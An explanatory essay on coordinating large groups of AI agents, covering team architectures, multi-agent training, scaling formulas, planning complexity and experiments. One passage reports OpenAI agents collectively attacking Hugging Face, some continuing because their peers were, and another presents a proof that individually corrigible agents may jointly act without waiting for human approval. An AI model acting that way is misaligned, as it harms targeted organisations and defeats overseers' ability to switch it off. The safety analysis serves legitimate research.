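# Coordinating large numbers of AI agents: what small teams show and whether the behaviour of thousands can be predicted

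## What AI agents are and how small teams of them work

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, a memory and a goal. A chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas the software running an agent keeps calling the model. The model writes a command, such as a web search or code to run. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the model then writes another command. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit on time or computation. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) similarly defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

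Computer scientists were studying groups of software agents decades before language models existed, and they defined an agent more strictly. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) wrote that an intelligent agent in this older sense reacts to its surroundings, takes initiative, and behaves socially, meaning it can compete, negotiate and cooperate with other agents. They argued that language models had the first two properties but mostly lacked social behaviour because developers had trained them in isolation to answer users. That was a fair description of the models of 2025, but it fits those of 2026 less well because some developers have changed how they train them.

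People run several agents on one task because a single agent works one step at a time, and everything it reads accumulates in its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. Several agents can work simultaneously, each with its own context window. Most teams have a handful of members, but since 2026 some groups have had a thousand or more, and OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem. Small teams are much cheaper to study, which raises the question of how much they reveal about groups of thousands.

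Group size, written n or N, is the number of agents that can affect one another. A hundred copies of a model that attempt the same problem without any contact are therefore a hundred groups of one. Coordination means settling who works on what and who tells what to whom. Coordination overhead is the computation and time that go into messages, waiting, duplicated work and merging results rather than into the task, and it tends to grow as a group does. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes an extreme case from one informal test. Researchers gave 50 agents three hours to build a civilization in the video game Minecraft, and four of the agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to apply one piece of bone meal to one block of wheat, a task that would have taken a few seconds.

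### Three ways to arrange a team

The simplest arrangement barely counts as a team. Independent agents attempt a task in parallel without communicating, and afterwards some procedure chooses one result or pools them all. Nothing passes between the agents; only their finished answers reach the selector. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the attempts are truly independent, and a correct answer is easy to recognise, then the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

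$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and four agents this gives about 59%. Researchers call the method best-of-N. Where nobody can recognise a correct answer on sight, the selector can take the most common one instead. This kind of vote raised the score of Minerva, a mathematical language model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a standard set of problems, though the gain levelled off before 100 samples, according to slides for a Stanford (2026) course. Grok 4 Heavy, a 2025 product from xAI, similarly ran several instances on the same task in parallel, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025).

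In a team of orchestrator and workers, one agent divides the task, assigns the parts to others and combines their results. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well models act as the orchestrator, defines this arrangement formally. The orchestrator creates each worker while the task is running and specifies its role, the model that will run it, the tools it may use, and a local context containing its part of the task. In the basic version, workers don't communicate with one another, so a worker's findings can reach the others only through the orchestrator.

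A peer team has no appointed leader, and its members communicate directly or through a shared board. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) built a simple peer team in which every member is a copy of the same model working on its own copy of the task. Each agent has one tool for sending text to a teammate or to everybody, and another for fetching unread messages. When a message arrives, the software tells the recipient who sent it, but the recipient must call the second tool to read it. Agents share information only through these messages and never see one another's reasoning or search results directly.

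Leaders can still appear in a peer team. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes how one of about 1,200 OpenAI agents sharing a message board in July 2026 became a leader almost purely through the information it happened to find and post. The essay also classifies groups by how many people give them instructions and how many companies supply the agents. Nearly all the teams that researchers have studied closely are the easy case, in which one user gives the instructions and one company supplies the models.

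Real systems also mix the arrangements. *ArcticSwarm*, a research system from September 2026, has both an orchestrator that hands out tasks to at most 16 workers and a shared board. A worker that finishes its task returns to a pool and reviews other work when it is next idle. The same agent can therefore be a "browsing agent" at one time and a "reviewer" at another. The surrounding software switches its role by changing its instructions, its tools and its access to the board.

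### One research task, from question to answer

Anthropic's research system of 2025 is old by the standards of the field, but the company described it in unusual detail, and it makes a good specimen of an orchestrator with workers. One of Anthropic's own test questions asked for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Suppose that the orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, creates four workers for it. (The usual number was three to five.)

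The lead agent first makes a plan and saves it to an external memory, because the software cuts off the agent's context once it passes 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Without the plan, the agent cannot tell which parts of the work are still missing. The lead agent then divides the task among the workers. For this question, a natural way is to give each worker a quarter of the companies.

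The lead agent then writes instructions for each worker, and this turned out to be much of the difficulty. Anthropic found that each worker needs an objective, a format for its output, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear limits on its part of the task. Early versions of the lead agent wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others investigated the same 2025 supply chains. The workers could not see one another's work, so none could notice the duplication.

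Each of the four workers now starts with a fresh context window that contains its own instructions and nothing from the other three. It searches, assesses the results, refines the query and searches again, often running three or more tools at once. It may read many pages about its quarter of the companies, but it sends back only a condensed list of names. The lead agent therefore receives four short lists instead of everything the workers read, which is a large part of the reason for dividing the work this way. Condensing also loses information, because the lead agent can't see a doubt that a worker left out of its list. Anthropic partly addressed this by letting workers store their full outputs in files and pass the lead agent a reference to them.

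The lead agent waits until all four workers have reported. While it waits, it cannot redirect a worker, and one slow search delays the whole system. It then merges their lists, checks for gaps, and can create more workers to fill any it finds. Finally, a separate citation agent goes through the report and the documents and attaches a source to each claim.

On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2%. The single agent failed on a question about board members because it ran its searches slowly, one after another. For complex queries, running workers and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90%.

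By Anthropic's figures, a typical agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, from which Epoch AI calculated that the team used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. These figures are averages over ordinary use, not measurements from the test itself, but they make it unlikely that the 90.2% came from an equal-budget comparison, in which the team and the single agent may use the same total computation. Anthropic also found that the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and said that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens. The result is therefore good evidence that the system did better research, but only weak evidence that dividing the labour was the cause. The task was also unusually well suited to division,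 and Anthropic warned that multi-agent systems were a poor fit for work in which the parts depend on one another, as in most coding.

A good deal of that system was fixed in advance. Early versions had created 50 workers for simple questions, so Anthropic wrote rules into the prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that such hand-written rules would fade as developers trained models to make these decisions themselves, and to a fair extent they have. *Kimi K2.5*, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, can direct up to 100 workers through as many as 1,500 steps without predefined roles. Its successor, K2.6, raises the limits to 300 workers and 4,000 steps. These are the company's stated limits, and they don't show that 300 workers do better than 30. *ArcticSwarm*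 still relies partly on hand design, with the maximum number of workers and the minimum number of reviews fixed in its software.

### Training models to work with other agents

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. Until recently, the model made those attempts alone.

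In 2026 interviews summarised by the newsletter Understanding AI, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to reach objectives together. He called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to work through problems alone, and incoming messages disrupted them. Brown attributed the eventual success mainly to models becoming more general and capable, and did not say what else OpenAI had changed. He would not give the multi-agent method even 10% of the credit for the company's best-known mathematical result.

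Any such training has to deal with credit assignment, which means working out which agent's actions deserve the reward. If three of the four workers in the earlier example return perfect lists but the fourth misses a company, the final answer is wrong and the score is zero. Applying that score to every worker discourages three of them from doing what they did correctly. Training can also reinforce idleness when a team gets the right answer even though one member did nothing useful. A judge could in principle score each agent separately, but the value of a message often depends on what another agent did with it ten steps later.

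The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a way round the problem. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and froze the workers, which ran on fixed earlier versions of the model. From the orchestrator's side a worker's output is then like the result of a web search, a fact about the environment, and there is only one agent left to credit or blame. The reward has three terms:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

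The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final answer. Moonshot added the other two because orchestrators failed in two ways. In serial collapse, the orchestrator stops delegating and does everything itself, so $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards it for creating workers. That reward encourages spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator collects more reward by creating many workers without dividing the task sensibly. The $r_{\text{finish}}$ term therefore rewards subtasks that workers complete. Moonshot reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero over the course of training, so that by the end only the quality of the answer counted.

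Moonshot also limited time in a way that favours sensible division. It counted "critical steps", the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest worker in each round:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right).$$

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step and its four workers take 9, 10, 12 and 30. The round takes 31 critical steps, although the agents take 62 in all. If the orchestrator divides the same work more evenly, into 15, 15, 15 and 16 steps, the round takes 17. A fifth worker helps only if it shortens the longest job. Moonshot never told the model in its prompts to work in parallel. It chose tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its allowance, and left the orchestrator to find the solution.

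The drawback of freezing the workers is that they learn nothing about working in a team. The full algorithm is also not public, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), so outsiders cannot easily check the method.

Jha and colleagues took the other road and trained every member of a peer team. They had eight teams of four attempt each problem separately. A team earns nothing if it fails. If any member succeeds, the team earns 1 minus a charge of up to 0.25 for the tokens it used. The training then compares each team with the average of the eight:

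$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}.$$

Here $R_g$ is the reward of team $g$, $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation over the eight teams, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every token written by any member of team $g$ receives the same credit $A_g$. An idle member of a winning team gets undeserved credit on that problem, but the effect cancels out if idleness is equally common in the losing teams. If idleness is more common in the losing teams, the training discourages it. The method doesn't require working out how much credit each member deserves, but it does require many attempts.

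Jha and colleagues tested a seemingly simpler approach, rewarding each agent for its own success. In one task, each of four agents held a private number, and the team succeeded if any member submitted all four in order. Teams succeeded 93% of the time with a shared reward but only 13% with individual rewards. Sending its own number helped only an agent's teammates, so the individually rewarded agents learned to read other messages before sending anything, and many ended up never sending at all. In a second task, finding the exit of a maze, individual rewards did about as well as shared ones. Any agent could find the exit alone, and a teammate's report helped whoever read it. The experiment covers two tasks, very small models and one training run per condition, so the exact percentages may not replicate. The collapse of sharing is easier to believe because it has a clear mechanism.

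### Emergent behaviour and the meanings of "predictable"

After training, about 80% of the teams in the number task had settled into the same routine, in which each agent broadcast its number exactly once, and early. No rule required this, and an agent studied alone could not show it because it would have nobody to broadcast to. An emergent behaviour is a pattern like this, which nobody programmed into the group and which is not visible in a single agent. Whether a behaviour was programmed is a matter of degree. The prompt in this experiment contained an example of a broadcast, so the agents did not invent the idea, but they did converge on when and how often to use it. Emergence can also be a nuisance. Anthropic found that small changes to its lead agent altered the workers' behaviour in ways its engineers had not foreseen.

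La Malfa and colleagues report that researchers also call a behaviour emergent if nobody could have predicted it from a static analysis of the agents and their environment. They distinguish weak emergence, where the pattern follows from the parts and their interactions, from strong emergence, where explaining the pattern requires new laws or assumptions. Weak emergence is compatible with prediction, at least in principle. Whether anybody can make the prediction in practice depends on what "predictable" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

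A group may be predictable in the sense that someone can calculate its behaviour from measurements of one agent. The best-of-N formula does this, using $p$ measured on a single agent to calculate the result for any N. It can be badly wrong even when the agents never communicate. If a model always solves half the problems in a set and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 0.5, and the formula gives a success rate of 94% for four copies. They will actually solve 50%, because they all fail on the same problems. Real copies also tend to fail together, though to a lesser degree. In the maze task, agents without messages tended to take the first door on the list, and they did much worse when the exit was behind the third.

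When agents communicate, experimenters also have to measure how they react to one another. They can do this by estimating the response function, which is the probability that an agent makes a choice given what it sees others doing. An experimenter can show an agent a board on which three of ten others have picked plan A, repeat this many times, and record how often the agent also picks A, then do the same with four of ten, five of ten and so on. The experimenter can use the resulting curve to calculate where a whole population should end up without running one, assuming the agent responds in the group as it did in the experiment.

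Extrapolating from smaller groups requires no theory of how a single agent behaves. Researchers run teams of increasing size, fit a trend and extend it, but the trend may change beyond the largest team they measured. Jha and colleagues trained teams of four and tested them with up to sixteen members. On the number task, their method kept a clear advantage over its rivals at twelve agents, but every method struggled at sixteen, which nobody could have predicted from the 93% result with four. For very large groups, there may be no smaller runs to extrapolate from. Brown said he could not tell whether 1,000 agents would have done nearly as well as 10,000 on OpenAI's mathematical problem, because such runs are so expensive that the company had not tried it.

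The most demanding sense of prediction is a forecast, made before a real deployment runs, of what a particular group of agents will do with live tools, actual users and an open internet. Someone then has to compare the forecast with what happened. The forecast depends on facts that laboratory measurements don't supply, such as which instructions people will give and whether agents from other companies will turn up. Anthropic reports that agents with identical starting points can take entirely different routes to a valid answer, so forecasting the exact sequence of events is hopeless, but it might be possible to forecast how often the group finishes, stalls or does something forbidden. An accurate calculation or a smooth trend would help with such a forecast but would not be one, and an explanation that researchers find afterwards does not count as a forecast.

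## What mathematical models say about adding agents

The simplest calculation about a group of agents needs no measurements at all. If any agent may contact any other, a group of n agents has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

possible pairs, because each agent has n − 1 potential partners and multiplying the two counts every pair twice. Four agents form 6 pairs, ten form 45, a hundred form 4,950 and a thousand form 499,500. Going from four agents to a thousand multiplies the agents by 250 and the pairs by about 83,000.

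Most designs avoid nearly all of these links. A hierarchy in which every agent except the top one reports to a single superior has n − 1 links, or 999 for a thousand agents. But a lone orchestrator with 999 workers would have all of those links itself. If each worker returned a 500-token summary, the orchestrator would have to read about 500,000 tokens, more than twice the 200,000 that Anthropic's lead agent could hold. Layers of middle managers spread the load. If each manager has ten subordinates, three layers below the top agent can hold 1,110 agents, and no agent has more than eleven links. But a finding from one agent in the bottom layer may have to pass through five others to reach a colleague in the same layer, and each may condense it.

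A shared board needs only one link per agent, but it saves effort only if the agents read selectively. If a thousand agents each post one message and each agent reads all the others, they read 999,000 messages in total, two for every possible pair. Real agents ignore many of the messages they could read, so the number of pairs is a poor estimate of actual traffic. Counting pairs means assuming that every link is in use and takes the same effort.

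### How much faster a larger group works

Computer scientists have used Amdahl's law since the late 1960s to calculate the speed-up from dividing a task when part of it is indivisible. If f is the share of the work that agents can do in parallel, then n agents finish faster than one agent by a factor of

$$S(n) = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}.$$

If a job takes one agent 100 minutes, and 5 of those go into planning and merging that only one agent can do, then 95% of the work can be done in parallel. Ten agents finish in 14.5 minutes (about 6.9 times as fast), a hundred in just under 6 minutes (16.8 times), and a thousand in about 5.1 minutes (19.6 times). Going from 100 agents to 1,000 saves 51 seconds, and no number of agents can get the speed-up past 20 times.

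Amdahl's law assumes that the parallel part divides evenly among any number of agents, that communication takes no time and that the indivisible part stays the same size. Agents built on language models can break all three assumptions. Workers duplicate one another's searches, one slow worker delays the rest, and an orchestrator with more workers has more results to merge. The law can also underestimate the speedup. People tend to give larger groups larger tasks, in which planning may take a smaller share of the time, and one agent's discovery can save the others a long search.

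The universal scalability law, which the performance analyst Neil Gunther developed for computer systems, adds a cost for keeping the members of a group consistent with one another:

$$C(n) = \frac{n}{1 + \alpha(n-1) + \kappa\, n(n-1)}.$$

Here α represents waiting and other indivisible work. When κ = 0, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law with α = 1 − f. The new term contains n(n − 1), which is twice the number of pairs, so κ in effect measures the delay each pair adds. When κ is above zero, output rises to a peak at $n^* = \sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\kappa}$ and then falls.

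Suppose that α is 0.05, as in the 100-minute job, and κ is 0.0001. These values are illustrative, not measured. Each additional agent then adds 0.6 seconds of coordination time to the job, because every other agent has one more agent to keep up with. The speed-up peaks at 14.4, with about 97 agents. A thousand agents take 15.1 minutes, which is longer than ten agents take.

The example also shows that someone who tested only a small team could not tell which law applied. With ten agents, the two laws predict finishing times of 14.5 and 14.6 minutes, a gap of about five seconds that ordinary variation between runs would easily hide. With a thousand agents, the predictions differ by a factor of three.

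Gunther's formula assumes that every agent has to stay up to date with every other agent, and that this takes the same effort for each pair. A hierarchy, or agents that stop reading most messages, would shrink the last term and move the peak to a larger number of agents, possibly a much larger one. Reducing κ to a hundredth of its value moves the peak from about 97 agents to about 970.

Economists usually leave out the mechanism and summarise diminishing returns with a single exponent:

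$$\text{output} \propto n^{\lambda}.$$

λ is called the "stepping on toes" parameter. At λ = 1, doubling the workers doubles the output. When λ is between 0 and 1, adding workers gets the job done sooner but takes more hours of work in total. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Ord considers this close to economists' estimates for human teams. The newsletter doesn't give the measurements behind the range, so it is hard to know which tasks and group sizes it covers, and it is best treated as rough.

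At λ = 0.6, a hundred agents produce about 16 times as much as one agent, and 10,000 produce about 250 times as much. Each of the 10,000 is about 2.5% as productive as an agent working alone. The output of 10,000 agents varies widely with λ, from 100 times that of one agent at λ = 0.5 to about 630 times at λ = 0.7.

The table shows the speed-up or output relative to one agent under each formula, with the constants used above.

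| Agents | Amdahl's law, 95% parallel | Gunther's law, α = 0.05, κ = 0.0001 | Power law, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.48 | 3.47 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 6.90 | 6.85 | 3.98 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 14.4 | 15.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.63 | 63.1 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.95 | 251 |

At a hundred agents, the three formulas nearly agree. At 10,000, their predictions range from less than one agent's output to 251 times one agent's output. Different constants would change all these numbers, but the power law would still have no ceiling or peak, so it is the riskiest of the three to extend beyond the sizes at which it has been measured. λ may not stay constant either. Better training could raise it, and Understanding AI suggests that it may be higher for long tasks on which agents can check their progress, such as AI research.

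Some forecasts about AI depend heavily on this exponent. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, calculates that doubling output takes four times the input at an exponent of 0.5, 32 times at 0.2 and 1,024 times at 0.1. He contrasts these figures with the assumptions in models where AI systems speed up AI research. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, which is λ = 1. Alan Chan and colleagues assumed in 2026 that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which implies an exponent of roughly 1.4. Naam argues that experiments with larger teams support neither assumption. He also distinguishes speed from the ability to solve harder problems. None of these formulas includes that distinction, and all rest on the assumption that one agent would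 eventually solve the problem.

### Copies of one model as evidence

People also add agents to make an answer more reliable, by averaging their estimates or having them vote. This works best when the agents make unrelated mistakes. Copies of one model share their training, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two agents, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. If each agent's estimate has variance $s^2$, the average of n estimates has variance $s^2\,(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$, whereas the average of m independent estimates has variance $s^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that would be as informative as the n correlated ones:

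$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With ρ = 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent agents, a hundred are worth 4.8 and a thousand are worth 4.98. The limit is 1/ρ, or 5 here. Fifty copies each of two models with unrelated errors would be worth 9.3, almost twice as much as a hundred copies of one model. Different models' errors are unlikely to be completely unrelated, so the real gain would be smaller, but a second model would still help far more than another 900 copies of the first.

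The formula applies to averages of numbers and, more loosely, to votes. It doesn't apply directly when agents search for an answer that anyone can recognise as correct, because only one agent needs to find it. It also assumes that ρ is the same for every pair of agents and stays fixed, but communication can easily change it. Agents may remove errors by checking one another's work, but they increase the correlation when they copy one another. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which conformity could drive populations of individually well-behaved agents into stable states of bad behaviour.

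Correlation matters for safety as well as accuracy. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and some of the agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that this suggests that when one copy of a model misbehaves in a particular situation, other copies are likely to do the same. He suggests that agents can pass ideas to one another, or that a feature of their shared environment, such as a company's code repository, can set off the same behaviour in all of them without any contact. He therefore recommends monitoring a group with a different model, ideally one from a different family. Anderson gives no value for the correlation and describes his reading of the incident as somewhat speculative.

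### Planning when nobody sees everything

The speed-up formulas assume a sensible division of labour. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proved that finding the best division can be extraordinarily hard if each agent sees only part of the situation. In the paper's model, each agent receives its own observation at every step and chooses an action. The agents' combined actions determine their shared reward and the probabilities of what happens next. A planner who knows these rules must give each agent a policy in advance, meaning an action for every sequence of observations it might receive. The problem is to decide whether any set of policies achieves at least a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps.

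When one agent sees the full state, the problem is in the class P, so a computer can solve it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem's description. When one agent has a partial view, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The known exact methods for it take exponential time in the worst case. When two or more agents have different partial views, the problem is complete for NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time), so no polynomial-time method can solve it, and an exact method most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. For three or more agents, the same result holds even when their combined observations would reveal the full state.

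The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The environment picks two squares at random on a huge grid and tells each agent the position of only one. Each agent names a tile for its square, and they avoid a penalty only if both choices could belong to the same valid tiling of the whole grid. Since neither agent knows the other's square, they can be sure of success only by agreeing on a complete valid tiling beforehand. Forty coin flips are enough to pick two squares on a grid of more than a million, so a problem with a short description can require a plan that assigns a tile to each of more than a million squares.

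The survey *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty to the lack of a common belief state, a single summary of what the whole group has reason to believe so far. If the agents share every observation with one another, the problem becomes one for a single planner again. Partial communication may not help as much. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, studied several restricted versions of the problem and found that adding communication did not change the worst-case difficulty of any of them. This may be because agents that share only some of what they see must also plan what to say. Agents built on language models usually share only some of what they see, because a thousand agents that shared everything would quickly fill one another's context windows.

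Goldman and Zilberstein also found special cases that can be solved in polynomial time, including some in which the agents pursue a definite goal and one agent's actions do not affect another's situation. Dividing a list of companies among four researchers is close to this. The result of Bernstein and colleagues concerns finding the exact optimum in the worst case, for a planner who knows all the probabilities. Real agents don't know the probabilities and only need a plan that is good enough. The theorem rules out a general method that always finds the best plan efficiently, but it is no reason to expect a thousand agents to fail, especially as the difficulty already appears with two.

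### When a group lacks a property that every member has

In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved that agents that are corrigible individually, meaning that they allow humans to oversee them and switch them off, may not be corrigible as a group. Careful testing of one agent is therefore not enough to show that a group of such agents is equally safe.

In their model, an agent can act at once, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off. The human knows the true value of the action but sometimes makes mistakes, to a degree β. An agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either alternative. If it believes that the action is worth μ on average, with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ, it is corrigible exactly when

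$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

An agent waits unless it is confident enough. When σ and β both equal 1, the limit is 0.5.

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the group problem with two agents that each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60, so the joint value is 0.4 times the value of agent 1's campaign plus 0.6 times the value of agent 2's. The table gives the payoff each agent expects, with agent 1's first.

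| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers to wait (0.49 against 0.48), and agent 2 likewise prefers to wait when agent 1 is off. Each is therefore corrigible by itself. But if both are waiting, agent 1 expects to do slightly better by acting (0.41 against 0.39). Agent 2 then prefers to act as well (0.10 against 0.03). In the only stable outcome where each agent makes a definite choice, both launch their campaigns without asking.

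Both agents want the firm to profit, so the failure doesn't come from selfishness. Each expects the other's campaign to lose money, and if it waits, the manager might run only that campaign, so it acts to prevent this. The failure occurs only if the agents disagree with each other's forecasts and think the manager may choose badly. If they believed the manager never made mistakes, waiting would never be worse than acting.

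Individually corrigible agents remain corrigible as a group, however many there are, if the value of their actions together equals the sum of the actions' separate values. Even a small interaction between the actions can break this guarantee. For example, if σ and β are again 1, an agent that values its own action at 0.4 waits, because the limit is 0.5. But if two agents' actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, the agent values its contribution at 0.55 when the other acts, and it no longer waits. Teams usually exist because their members' work interacts, so the values probably rarely add exactly.

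The theorem shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it would happen. Agrawal and colleagues mainly analysed two agents that choose simultaneously, cannot communicate, hold fixed beliefs and calculate expected payoffs. Agents built on language models may meet none of these conditions. Communication could help them agree to wait, or it could spread the decision to act among them.

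## Experiments comparing small teams with a single agent

A fair comparison between a team and a single agent must account for how much computation each uses. Five agents that debate a question for two rounds make ten calls to the model, whereas an agent that answers straight away makes one. If the debate scores higher, the reason may be the messages between agents or the nine extra calls. Repeated attempts can raise scores even when no agent reads another's answer, as the vote among Minerva's samples did. An equal-compute comparison therefore lets the single agent use as much computation as the team, either for further attempts or for longer reasoning.

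Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single attempt. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared or reversed against a single agent that made several attempts and pooled them. Choi and colleagues (2025) provide a clear example. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, one attempt was correct 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five first answers, given before any agent had read another's, 74.7%. The debate also used more computation than the vote.

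### What an equal budget means

A budget can be a number of reasoning tokens, all tokens, dollars, minutes, independent attempts or uses of tools, and these can lead to very different comparisons. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and in each round after the first, every agent reads the question again together with the latest messages from the other K − 1 agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the debate uses as many tokens as

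$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

separate attempts, where r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, this gives 20 attempts. If the budget is a number of calls, the single agent gets only 10. If it is money, and a token costs five times as much to write as to read, the single agent gets about 13. By the clock, the debate lasts about as long as two calls, because the five agents work simultaneously, so an agent that reasons step by step has time for only two.

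A team can therefore use more tokens than a single agent but finish sooner. Teams are not always faster, though. In a route-finding experiment in *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), a team and a single agent each ran twenty times. Their median search times differed by only 7 seconds, but the team ended with the better score in eighteen of the runs, a difference that comparing times alone would have missed.

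Researchers can rarely equalise every resource at once, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule doesn't require them to. A result counts in favour of teamwork only if the single agent had at least as much of the chosen resource as the team and did worse. It counts against teamwork if the single agent had no more than the team and did at least as well. Any other result leaves the question open.

### The study of 260 configurations

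Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran an unusually broad controlled comparison. The paper's latest version covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement and a benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked in five arrangements: a single agent, independent agents, an orchestrator with workers, a peer team, and a hybrid in which an orchestrator's workers could also message one another. All arrangements used the same prompts and tools, and the single agent could take more steps to make up for having no teammates.

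The table shows the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark and the best and worst team results that Kim and colleagues describe. The changes are relative, so +81% on Finance Agent means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | Orchestrator and workers, +81% | Independent agents, +57% |
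| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts on the web | 31.8% | Peer team, +9% | Independent agents, −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | Peer team, +6% | Independent agents, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent agents, +2% | Orchestrator and workers, −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent agents, −15% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent agents, −70% |

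On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the average is a poor guide to any particular task. Whether the task could be divided mattered more. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three steps. It looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. For the same job, an orchestrator assigned one worker to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Only the third assignment was necessary. In Finance Agent, by contrast, one worker could read the news, another the company's filings and a third the evidence about its operations, and the orchestrator could combine their findings.

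The independent agents did poorly, but the software only joined their answers together, without voting or choosing the best one. This is weaker than best-of-N, so the 70% loss on PlanCraft is not evidence against making several attempts and selecting one.

The token budgets also seem to have been unequal. Kim and colleagues report matching the reasoning tokens at about 4,800 per attempt. But by their own figures, a single agent and an orchestrator with workers had nearly the same overall success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), while the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token. That seems possible only if the teams used about three times as many tokens in total. The teams' losses are still good evidence, because extra tokens should have helped them. The gain on Finance Agent is harder to interpret, since some of it may have come from extra computation.

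### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known result is capability saturation, the idea that additional agents stop helping once a single agent is good enough at the task. It comes from a regression that predicts each configuration's score. In this regression, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P,$$

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression is zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Below the threshold, adding agents should help, and above it, adding agents should do harm.

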